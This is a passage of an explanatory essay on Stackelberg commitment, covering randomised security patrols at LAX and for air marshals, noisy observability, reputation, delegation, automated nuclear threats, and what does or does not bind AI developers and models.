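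A schedule that achieves the planned coverage probabilities may not exist if guards have to cover targets in fixed groups. An air marshal who flies out usually has to fly back, so each assignment covers a pair of flights. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) has an example that amounts to two outbound flights, two return flights and two marshals. The first marshal can take outbound flight 1 and return flight 1, or outbound flight 2 and return flight 2. The second can take outbound flight 1 and return flight 2, or outbound flight 2 and return flight 1. If each marshal picks a pair with equal probability, each flight has a one-half chance of getting the first marshal and a one-half chance of getting the second. Those chances add up to 1, as if every flight were always covered. But whichever pairs the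 marshals pick, they both end up on one of the flights, and another has no marshal.

A fast algorithm still finds the best schedule if all marshals can fly the same pairs. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr proved that the problem is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games, if the marshals can fly different pairs, as in the example.

For the US Federal Air Marshal Service, researchers handled this by building up the mixture gradually, using a method called ASPEN that Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) describe in *From physical security to cybersecurity*. With 1,000 flights and 20 marshals there are more than 10⁴¹ possible schedules, but some optimal mixture uses only a small number of them. ASPEN starts with a few schedules and finds the best mixture of those. It then searches for a new schedule that would improve the mixture, adds it and finds the best mixture again. When no new schedule would help, the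 mixture is optimal, although the computer has never listed most of the possible schedules.

### When the optimal commitment is also a Nash strategy

A defender often can't tell whether attackers have studied its schedule. If they haven't, the simultaneous game may be the better model, and its equilibrium could call for different coverage. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender can ignore this question in a broad class of security games, because every optimal commitment is also a strategy the defender could play in a Nash equilibrium. In these games, the attacker hits only one target, and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it.

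The proof compares both strategies with a third, which minimizes the attacker's best available payoff. A defender in a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game does the same. A security game may not be zero-sum, but rescaling the attacker's probabilities of hitting each target converts its equilibria into those of a zero-sum game without changing the defender's strategy.

An optimal commitment also minimises the attacker's best payoff. If it left the attacker with more than the minimum, the defender could add a little coverage to all the attacker's best targets at once, while keeping them the attacker's best options. The attacker would then strike a better-guarded target, so the original commitment can't have been optimal. The condition on groups of targets ensures that the defender can make this change.

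In these games, the attacker therefore gets the same payoff whether or not the defender leads, though the defender may still gain a little from leading. In the earlier example with two targets worth 4 and 1 to the attacker, suppose the defender loses 10 if an attack on the large target succeeds and 1 if an attack on the small one does.

| | Attacker's payoff | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
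| Even split that the attacker has studied | 2 | 5 |
| Simultaneous game | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Optimal commitment | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In both of the last two rows, the guard covers the large target with probability 0.8. In the simultaneous game, the attacker hits the large target one time in eleven, which makes the defender indifferent about where to post its guard. Under the commitment, the attacker sees that the targets are equally attractive and always hits the small one if it breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender can ensure that the attacker chooses the small target by raising the large target's coverage to 0.81, which lowers the defender's expected payoff by 0.01.

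Moving from an even split to the optimal commitment improves the defender's payoff by 4.2, but only 0.11 of that comes from leading. The rest comes from choosing the right probabilities, which the defender would also do in the simultaneous game. So in similar games, much of the apparent benefit of Stackelberg patrols may come from randomising well. Commitment also has a practical advantage that these payoffs don't include, because an attacker that has seen the schedule can respond to it without knowing the defender's payoffs, whereas in the simultaneous game it has to work out what the defender will do.

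Leading matters more when either condition fails. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game in which one guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker has no interest in 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather be attacked at 1 than at 2. In the simultaneous game, the guard always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who leads instead sends the guard to the second pair half the time. This leaves target 1 open often enough to attract the attacker, and the defender gets 9.5. The attacker's payoff also rises, from 3 to 3.5.

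In another of their games, the attacker strikes two of three targets at once and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded. For each of the other targets, the loss is 3 if unguarded and zero if guarded. Because a guard reduces the loss at target 1 by only 1, the defender never posts one there in the simultaneous game. The attacker always strikes target 1, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. If the defender instead commits first to guarding target 1 two thirds of the time, and the attacker observes this, the attacker strikes the other two targets and the defender's average loss falls to 5.

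Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the optimal commitment was not a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With a single attack and bundled targets, this happened in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and in none once there were enough possible schedules. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it happened in many games.

Los Angeles airport meets the condition on groups, because a dog or checkpoint there covers one place at a time. The air marshals don't meet it, because a marshal can't leave halfway through a round trip. In principle a marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but attackers would have to believe that the marshal wouldn't intervene in a hijacking on that leg.

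### What the deployments measured

The first deployed system, ARMOR, has scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since August 2007. IRIS, the system for air marshals, went into limited use on international flights in October 2009. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, compared both with other ways of scheduling guards:

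| System | Compared with | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR, dogs | Equal coverage of all terminals | Calculation from the game model | Defender's average payoff of 1.11 with three dogs, against −1.47 for equal coverage with six |
| ARMOR, checkpoints | A fixed rotation, and random roads with no repeats on consecutive days | Simulated attacker that watches for up to 100 days | Higher average payoff than either |
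| ARMOR, checkpoints | The 15 months before deployment | Police records | 30 drug offences found in 2008, against 4 before |
| IRIS | Equal coverage of all flights | Calculation with real flights and invented payoffs | Equal coverage earned 81 per cent as much in the largest region |

The calculations from the model are precise, but they assume the attacker that the schedules were built for. Given that attacker and those payoffs, an optimal schedule can't do worse than an equal one, so the results show only the size of the difference. They also can't separate leading from good randomisation, because equal coverage is neither an optimal commitment nor, usually, a Nash strategy. At the airport, the theorem implies that a defender playing the simultaneous game could have used the same schedule. (ARMOR allows for several types of attacker with different payoffs, which the theorem does not cover.)

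Comparing the new schedule with the police's own habits shows more clearly what changed. Officers had never put a checkpoint on the same road two days running, so an attacker who passed one on Monday knew that road would be clear on Tuesday. People are bad at randomising, and a computer that simply picked roads at random, each with equal probability, would have removed this pattern.

The police records come from the field, but they are hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues warn that the number of checkpoints varied over the period. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, add that a larger security budget had let the police run several checkpoints at a time instead of one. More checkpoints would find more drugs under almost any schedule. The drivers they caught probably hadn't studied the schedule first, as the model's attackers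 do. Drug finds are also a poor measure of deterrence, because a checkpoint that deterred every smuggler would find nothing.

An assistant chief of the airport police told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. Outside security specialists from Israel called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. The officers could override ARMOR's schedules but chose not to. The air marshals' internal evaluation found that IRIS met their requirements, but the service didn't disclose the details.

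Jain and colleagues decided against a long field trial alternating between the old and new schedules. A fair comparison would have required traffic, the economy and the attackers to stay the same for months. The trial would also have interfered with the commitment it was meant to test, because attackers watching the airport would have seen and responded to a mixture of the two schedules.

Other agencies used or tested later systems. According to Sinha and colleagues, PROTECT has scheduled Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011 and in New York since February 2012, and has spread to other ports, including Houston. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department ran field trials of TRUSTS, which schedules patrols on the city's Metro, including fare inspections. In April 2014, rangers tested PAWS, which plans patrols against poachers, in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Bulinski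 and colleagues cited all these systems in June 2026 as examples of real-world use, but the citation doesn't establish that any agency still runs them.

Jain and colleagues considered the agencies' continued use of ARMOR and IRIS perhaps the most conclusive evidence in favour of the systems. Continued use shows that officers found the schedules practical and trusted them, but it is weak evidence of the schedules' effect on attackers. Terrorist attacks are so rare that an agency would probably see none under a poor schedule either. Fare evasion and poaching are common enough that trials can compare the number of fines or snares found under different schedules. But patrols find more offences where they search harder, and a higher count could mean either better patrols or more crime.

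### Attackers who do not respond optimally

All these schedules depend on predicting how attackers will respond, but real attackers may misjudge the odds or overlook small differences. Researchers tested this with a computer game in which volunteers tried to steal gold from pirates and earned more money if they did well. The volunteers saw what each target was worth. Some were told nothing about how the pirates guarded the targets, while others were told as much as the exact probabilities. Taylor and colleagues report that ARMOR's schedules earned the defender more than equal coverage did in every condition, often by a large margin. Schedules that exploited the volunteers' mistakes did even better against some of them.

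Quantal response is one way to model such mistakes. The follower is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(λ × payoff). At λ = 0 the follower chooses at random, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches a best response. The Coast Guard's PROTECT uses a quantal response model of attackers to build its schedules.

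The game with targets worth 4 and 1 shows how this changes the schedule. Suppose the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains.

| Coverage of large target | Loss to an attacker that responds optimally | Loss to an attacker with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

When the defender covers the large target 80 per cent of the time, both targets are worth the same to the attacker, so the attacker's mistakes make no difference. Against an attacker with λ = 1, the defender can do better by covering the large target about 93 per cent of the time. The small target is then clearly the better choice, but the attacker still goes for the large one about a third of the time and usually finds it guarded. Compared with 80 per cent coverage, the heavier coverage lowers the defender's expected loss by 0.09 if λ is 1, but raises it by 0.13 if the attacker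 responds optimally.

The defender has more to fear from mistakes if it cares more than the attacker does about one of the targets. When the defender lost 10 from a successful attack on the large target and 1 from one on the small target, its average loss of 0.8 depended on the attacker always hitting the small target. An attacker that chose between the two equally attractive targets at random would raise the loss to 1.4. Mixed commitments usually have this instability. For ARMOR's dog patrols, Taylor and colleagues simulated an attacker that broke ties in the defender's favour, at random or against the defender, and found little difference in the defender's payoff. But Bulinski and colleagues point out that when scheduling constraints are tight, a defender may not be able to break a tie with a small adjustment.

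The payoffs may also be wrong. ARMOR's came from interviews with security experts, and attackers may have reason to feign preferences they don't have. Taylor and colleagues multiplied the defender's losses from successful attacks by four and found that the schedules stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is reassuring about errors in the defender's payoffs, but we would expect it, since the best coverage in the simple model doesn't depend on them. Errors about the attacker's payoffs are more serious. If the small target is worth 4 to the attacker, the attacker can expect 3.2 under the schedule that was meant to limit him to 0.8.

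### Where attacks fall, and whether they happen

In the basic model, the attacker always attacks something, so the defender's commitment can only influence which target the attacker picks and how likely that target is to be guarded. In the game where the defender stood to lose 10 or 1, the attacker chose the small target with probability 10/11 when both players moved simultaneously and with probability 1 when the defender led. By Dahl's measure, the defender's power over that choice was therefore only 1/11.

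Now suppose the attacker can stay away and get 0.9 from doing something else. It expects only 0.8 from attacking under coverage of 0.8 and 0.2, so it stays away, but it expects 2 under an even split, so it attacks. Good coverage can therefore deter an attacker whose alternatives are nearly as attractive as attacking, though equal coverage is sometimes enough. In one of the simulations by Jain and colleagues, one type of attacker had the option not to attack, and with two or more checkpoints it stayed away under both equal coverage and the optimal schedule.

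The patrol schedule doesn't determine whether there are any attackers, what they want or what else they could do. If the alternative worth 0.9 is an attack on a different airport, the defender's payoff improves while someone else's gets worse, and the model includes only the improvement. The defender also can't easily check whether it has deterred anyone. Taylor and colleagues note that this would require knowing how many attacks the security measures prevented, which is generally impossible to measure.

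## What makes a commitment believed

A patrol schedule can influence an attacker only if the attacker learns the schedule and expects the police to keep to it. Leader–follower models assume both conditions, but in practice one or the other often fails. Followers may observe the leader's choice imperfectly or have to spend resources to observe it at all, and the leader may still be able to change it.

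### A signal that is occasionally wrong

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if one player still moves first but the other sees the move imperfectly. His example resembles a duopoly in which each firm has only two outputs to choose from. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, to which we can add names for the actions:

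| | Follower plays Small | Follower plays Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays Medium | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets more from Medium than from Large in either column, so in the simultaneous game both players choose Medium and get 4. A leader that visibly commits to Large gets 5, because the follower's best response is Small.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's action, which is right 99 times in 100 and otherwise shows the other action. Can the leader still play Large for certain? Bagwell's reasoning runs as follows:

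1. In an equilibrium the follower's expectations are correct, so it is already sure that the leader has played Large.
2. If the signal shows Medium, the follower puts this down to an error. It plays Small whatever the signal shows.
3. The leader can therefore switch to Medium without any consequence, and get 6 instead of 5.
4. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader plays Large for certain.

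Medium, however, is an equilibrium. A follower that is sure of Medium dismisses a signal of Large and plays Medium, so the leader has no reason to change. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomises, is thus the outcome of the simultaneous game, and the leader's gain falls from 1 to 0. This holds for any error rate, even one in a million, as long as either signal can follow either action. But if the signal is perfect, a follower that sees Medium has to believe it, however sure it was of Large beforehand.

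Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader in this equilibrium plays Large with probability 0.99 and Medium with probability 0.01. A signal of Medium is then as likely to be a true report of Medium as a false report of Large, so the follower is indifferent between its two responses. It plays Small always after a signal of Large and with probability of about 0.49 after a signal of Medium. Large and Medium then each give the leader a payoff of 4.99. The leader keeps almost all of its gain because it sometimes plays Medium, which gives the follower a reason to respond to the signal.

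The same game has a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays Large only 1 per cent of the time and gets 4.01. Turocy calculates that the equilibrium favouring the leader exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a selection theory that picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. But Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, report that Oechssler and Schlag tried various learning and evolutionary processes, and almost all led back to the simultaneous outcome. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that a leader that must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price can't rely on the mixed equilibrium. For games with many leaders and followers,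 Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that small noise roughly preserves at least one of the noiseless game's subgame perfect outcomes, provided that payoffs are generic.

### What players do with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin, who played a game with the same structure for money. Leaders earned 4.80 marks if they played Large and the follower played Small, and 3.20 marks if both played Medium. Each student met a new partner in every round. In the noisy versions, the leader put a written decision in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong action on the outside. The follower responded to that action and only then opened the envelope.

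| Chance of a wrong signal | Rounds | Leaders playing Large, first round | Leaders playing Large, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, no leader plays Large when the follower sees only a noisy signal of the leader's move. Inexperienced leaders facing 10 per cent noise came fairly close to this, but they moved away from it with experience because they learned that followers trusted the signal. In the noisy versions, followers who saw a signal of Large answered with Medium in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders did oddly badly without noise, and Huck and Müller suspect that the simple version bored them.

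Given how leaders behaved, the followers were not making a mistake by responding to the signal. In the last of the five rounds with 10 per cent noise, 14 of the 20 leaders played Large, so a signal of Medium was correct with a probability of about 0.79. Bagwell's follower ignores the signal because it is certain of the leader's action before seeing it, but no follower in the laboratory had grounds for such certainty. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue more generally that, outside of theory, a follower nearly always has some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so a signal is useful to it and a leader that can influence the signal can gain by doing so.

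The experiment was small and offered each player only two options. Signals of Medium were also too rare to show whether experienced followers were randomising, as in van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, or believing the signal. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), added a fourth version of the game and again found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

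### Followers who have to pay to look

Checking the leader's output may also take time or money. In the duopoly with outputs of 12 and 6, a follower that is sure the leader has produced 12 will produce 6 whether it checks or not, so it won't pay anything to check. The leader could then cut its output unseen, so the two firms end up producing 8 each, the same as if neither had led.

Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests, in which players spend effort to win a prize, as lobbyists do over a law. They proved that any cost of observing the leader's effort, however small, removes the whole value of commitment. Randomising can't help the leader in these contests because, for any given chance that the follower is watching, the leader's expected payoff has a single peak. One level of effort is therefore strictly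 best, and the follower can work it out without looking. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, they extended the result to the standard Stackelberg duopoly and to markets where firms with differing products set prices. They also found that commitment regains its value if players make mistakes as in the quantal response model.

A leader does better when the follower can observe something the follower cannot predict. Morgan and Várdy compare contests with tournaments, where the second player can pay to see what the first player's effort achieved. A long jumper may know exactly how hard a rival will try and still want to know how far the rival jumped, because luck affects the distance. The follower therefore pays to see the result if the price is low enough, and the leader keeps the full value of moving first. In an earlier experiment by Morgan and Várdy, which Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarise,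 leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive.

Whether a follower sees the leader's commitment can be a matter of chance. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example in which the leader gets 6 in the simultaneous game and 7 if the follower is sure to see its commitment. If the follower expects the leader to commit, the leader can do otherwise and get 10 if the follower doesn't notice, or 6 if it does. Keeping the commitment is therefore worthwhile only if the follower notices at least three quarters of the time. If the follower notices no more than two thirds of the time, the leader gains nothing from moving first, so it can lose its whole advantage even when the follower usually notices.

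### Reputation

Visibility helps little if the leader can change its mind after the follower has responded. A leader that meets many followers in turn may still persuade them by its record. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies a long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once and see all earlier play. These opponents think it possible, though perhaps very unlikely, that the player is of a type that always plays its best single-action commitment. Levine and Fudenberg proved that the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a lower bound that approaches the payoff from commitment as the player becomes more patient.

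In the game with four outcomes, the leader wants followers to believe that it will play Down, so that they play Right and it gets 2. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the leader is a committed type, which always plays Down. A follower plays Left only if it thinks Down is at most 50 per cent likely. If the leader then plays Down, seeing this at least doubles the next follower's belief that the leader is the committed type. Nine doublings take that belief from 0.001 to above one half, so at most nine followers can play Left against a leader that keeps playing Down. The leader gets 0 from each of those followers and 2 from each of the others.

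Whether this is worthwhile depends on the leader's patience, which economists measure by a discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.99, a leader who has nine bad rounds at the start still averages 1.83 per round, compared with 1 in the simultaneous game. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average is only 0.77, and the leader may prefer to take 1 per round from the start.

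This leader is free to play Up on any day, but it keeps playing Down because followers would notice if it stopped. A reputation therefore covers only what followers can see, and Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when different strategies look the same from outside. This problem is especially serious for threats, because if every follower complies, nobody finds out whether the leader would have carried out the threat.

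The leader may also control the record of its past actions. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) shows that when a patient player can erase its past actions from that record, building a reputation involves a delay that lowers its payoff. Players who expect to last longer build their reputations more slowly, because their opponents think less of them while their records are short.

### Handing the decision to someone else

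A leader can also leave the decision to someone with different aims. Schelling observed that extortionists use thugs and sadists to collect their money, because victims believe such people would carry out a threat that a calculating employer would rather drop.

The duopoly offers a milder example. Suppose the two firms choose their outputs at the same time, but one owner has publicly hired a manager whose pay depends on revenue alone. This manager ignores the production cost of 6 per unit, so the firm's best response to a rival output of *r* is (30 − *r*)/2 instead of (24 − *r*)/2. In equilibrium the firms produce 12 and 6, and the owner earns 72, the same as a leader would. The owner doesn't need to move first, because the manager will want to produce 12 when the firms choose their outputs.

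The rival has to know about the contract and trust that it will last. If the owner could quietly tell the manager to maximise profit, a rival that suspected this would return to 8. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concluded that contracts outsiders can't see don't work as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating an agent, and if the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. But he thought that these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that an employer writes only to motivate its agent or to share risk can also commit the agent in its dealings with others.

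A leader can often revoke a commitment but loses something by doing so. In the bargaining theory that Chlass and Miettinen build on, if a bargainer can choose whether to back out and both sides know the size of that loss, they reach an efficient outcome, and the commitment typically affects only how they share the gains.

Software can serve as the agent too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. It suggests that delegation works as a commitment because people can't change course midway when they react emotionally to others. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites evidence that people behave more dishonestly when they delegate to AI. These findings are compatible, since an agent that holds people to their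 instructions does so whether or not the instructions are fair.

### Threats left to a machine

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out could be suicidal. An automated launch system might make such a threat believable, since a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless its programmers had made it take them into account. The Soviet Union had a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker.

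In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes threats more persuasive. Their respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. In another, he explicitly threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Some respondents read that he would order the launch himself, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically. Respondents who were MPs read both.

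| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated compared with ordinary explicit threat | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20 per cent strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9 per cent |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 UK MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) | About 9 points lower |

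In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped this sentence from the later studies because a real system might well include an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy it became too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The MPs' answers don't quite fit the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable, because automation made them more willing to give in without making them think Russia was more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case, or that they may have thought backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters.

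These answers come from a hypothetical scenario in which the leader's commitment is perfectly visible. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the film *Dr. Strangelove* on the merits of an irrevocable doomsday machine, but in the film the machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't announced it yet.

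Respondents in the first study also put the likelihood of an accidental launch over 13 points higher under automation, although the MPs' estimates did not differ significantly. A leader that makes itself unable to reconsider also can't correct an error. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the warning on.

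### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program could in principle meet both conditions. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes an extreme case, the "program equilibrium" that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code before choosing. One program that works cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

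Suppose a leader submits this program, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. A follower that submits an identical copy gets 3. If it submits any other program, the leader defects and the follower gets at most 1. Copying is therefore the follower's best response, and both players get 3 in a game they play only once. The follower doesn't have to trust the leader's intentions, because it can read the code that determines the leader's move.

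The rule is brittle because it would defect against a program that behaved identically but contained one extra space. The leader could also do better by submitting a program that cooperates with probability 0.35 if the other program always cooperates, and defects otherwise. The follower would then get 1.05 by cooperating, slightly more than the 1 it could get otherwise, and the leader would get 4.3. Readable code thus makes extortion as believable as cooperation. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes the same point about advanced AI systems, where credible commitment and transparency could stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but could also make threats more efficient.

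### What binds an AI system

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could be much better at showing others how they work. Current language models are poorly suited to this because their behaviour depends on their weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can tell from the weights what a model will do in a given situation. Two copies of the same model could apply Tennenholtz's rule by checking that their weights and instructions match, but a person dealing with the model has no equivalent check.

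A deployed model is bound in one respect, because its weights stay the same during a conversation. A user can't bargain with it by making its policy turn out badly, just as a player can't bargain with an extortionist who has set a rule and left. But the weights don't bind the developer, who can replace the model, and the company that runs it can change its instructions at any time, usually out of the user's sight.

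Users see only a model's outputs, and one output reveals little about a policy that involves probabilities or treats different users differently. Many users together could learn more, as attackers do by watching patrols, but each user mostly sees only their own conversations. A good record also may not carry over to the next model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and found that cooperation varied between developers and between generations of models.

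Some developers publish the policy they intend their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models. Both companies have revised these documents over time. A program in Tennenholtz's game acts directly, whereas a specification of this kind guides the training of the model that acts. Readers learn what the developer was aiming for, which is a noisy signal of what the model will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument implies that such a signal is still worth having for users who are unsure what to expect. But reading a long document takes time, and a developer can't count on influencing users who never look at it.

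A specification also leaves a lot to the model's judgement, so at most it commits the developer to a range of behaviour. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study leaders that can bind themselves only to a set of actions. If the available sets divide the leader's options into successive intervals, its payoff lies between what it gets with no commitment and with full commitment. In the duopoly, suppose a leader can promise either to produce at least 10 units or to produce less than 10. If it promises at least 10, it produces exactly 10, the follower produces 7, and the leader earns 70. If it promises less than 10, both firms produce 8, as they would without a commitment. Bizzotto and colleagues found that with other kinds of sets, a leader can get less than its lowest payoff in the simultaneous game.

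By the same test, a rule in a specification gives a developer power as a leader only if it forbids something the developer would otherwise be tempted to do. A rule against favouring advertisers' products, for example, could make users more willing to follow a model's recommendations because the developer could earn money by breaking it. A rule against something that no developer would want to do reassures poorly informed users but doesn't constrain the developer.

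The developer can rewrite the document, so any binding force it has must come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the developer's reputation. A developer deals with millions of users over many years, roughly like Levine and Fudenberg's patient player, and publishing a rule makes breaches easier to recognise and report. Reputation works best for rules about what a model says openly, such as whether it will help with a certain kind of request. It works badly when no single conversation would reveal a breach, as with a slight tilt in which products the model recommends. An outside auditor could detect such a tilt, and a contract could impose penalties for it.

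Releasing a model's weights would bind its developer more firmly in one way, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded, and anyone can run one to see how the model behaves. But anyone who runs a copy can also retrain it or give it new instructions, and users of an online service generally can't tell which version is answering them.

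## How people respond to a committed leader

In theory, the follower cares only about its own payoff, so a leader can leave it almost indifferent and still get the response it wants. A person in the follower's position may also care how much the leader gets. In experiments with markets, repeated prisoner's dilemmas and bargaining games, many followers gave up money to hold back a greedy leader. Some did this on purpose, whereas the volunteers who attacked guarded targets lost money because they misjudged the odds.

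### Greedy leaders in the duopoly

Huck, Müller and Normann (2001), in *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, compared markets in which one firm chose its output first with markets in which both firms chose at once. Participants played the duopoly described earlier, for which theory predicts that each firm produces 8 without a leader, and that the leader produces 12 and the follower 6 with one. Some participants kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners between rounds.

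Leading mattered, but less than the theory predicts. Total output was higher with a leader than without one, whether or not partners stayed together. But Müller and Tan (2011) report in *Who acts more like a game theorist?* that leaders on average produced less than the predicted 12 and followers more than the predicted 6. Strangers who chose at the same time settled on the equilibrium, so the players probably understood the market well enough. Huck, Müller and Normann attribute the departures from the theory to followers' dislike of earning less than their leaders. In the predicted outcome, the leader earns 72 and the follower 36.

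Followers can act on this dislike while giving up little profit. If the leader produces 12, a follower that produces *d* units more than its best response of 6 loses *d*² and costs the leader 12*d*. By producing 8, for example, it gives up 4 and leaves the leader with 48 instead of 72. Producing just two thirds of a unit extra cancels the leader's gain of 8 and costs the follower only 0.44. The follower's profit barely changes near its best response, while the leader's falls steadily with every unit the follower adds.

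Müller and Tan fitted followers' choices using the economists Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. To see how a leader should act towards such a follower, suppose, in a simple version of the model, that the follower counts each unit by which it trails the leader as a loss of half a unit and doesn't mind being ahead.

| Leader's output | Output of a follower that maximises profit | Leader's profit | Output of a follower that dislikes trailing | Leader's profit |
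|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 9 | 54 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 8.67 | 53.3 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 8 | 48 |

Against the follower that dislikes trailing, the leader does best by producing 8, which earns it 64, the same as it would earn without leading. If it produces 12 instead, it earns 16 less. In this model, the leader gains from moving first only if the follower counts each unit by which its profit trails the leader's as a loss of less than one seventh of a unit, so even mild resentment removes the advantage.

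As the leader's output grows, the output of this follower falls, rises and then falls again. Müller and Tan found the same pattern in the average responses of real followers, with the rise at around 8 units. In their experiment, 324 people played the same market, either once or for 15 rounds. Some played alone and others in teams of three, which discussed their output in an online chat and had to agree on it unanimously. In single-round markets, teams and individuals did not differ significantly. Over 15 rounds, teams that led chose lower outputs than individuals, and teams that followed departed further from the best response. Discussion therefore did not correct the departures, although we would expect it to if they were careless slips.

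Some followers punished greedy leaders and rewarded modest ones until the last round, then simply maximised their profit, which suggests that they had been trying to influence how leaders would behave later. Players changed partners between rounds, but within pools small enough that they were likely to meet again. Other followers kept punishing and rewarding leaders in the last round, although they had nothing more to gain. A third group maximised profit throughout.

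A leader in these markets commits for only one round, so followers can punish it to teach it to ask for less in the next. A permanent commitment would remove that reason for punishing, but it would not stop followers who punish because they resent the outcome itself.

### Playing against an extortionate program

A computer program can keep to its rule however the follower behaves. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched 60 German biology students with programs for 60 rounds. They did not tell the students that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last. One program used the extortionate rule worked out earlier, which secures three times the follower's surplus. Another used a milder rule, which secures one and a half times the follower's surplus.

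The other two programs were generous. They measured payoffs against full mutual cooperation and took the larger share of any shortfall, either three times or one and a half times the follower's. All four programs made full cooperation the follower's best response. If the students had always cooperated, the extortionate programs would have earned more than the generous ones, but the opposite happened:

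| Program | Average if the student always cooperates, cents per round | Actual average, cents per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | 33.1 | 20.8 |
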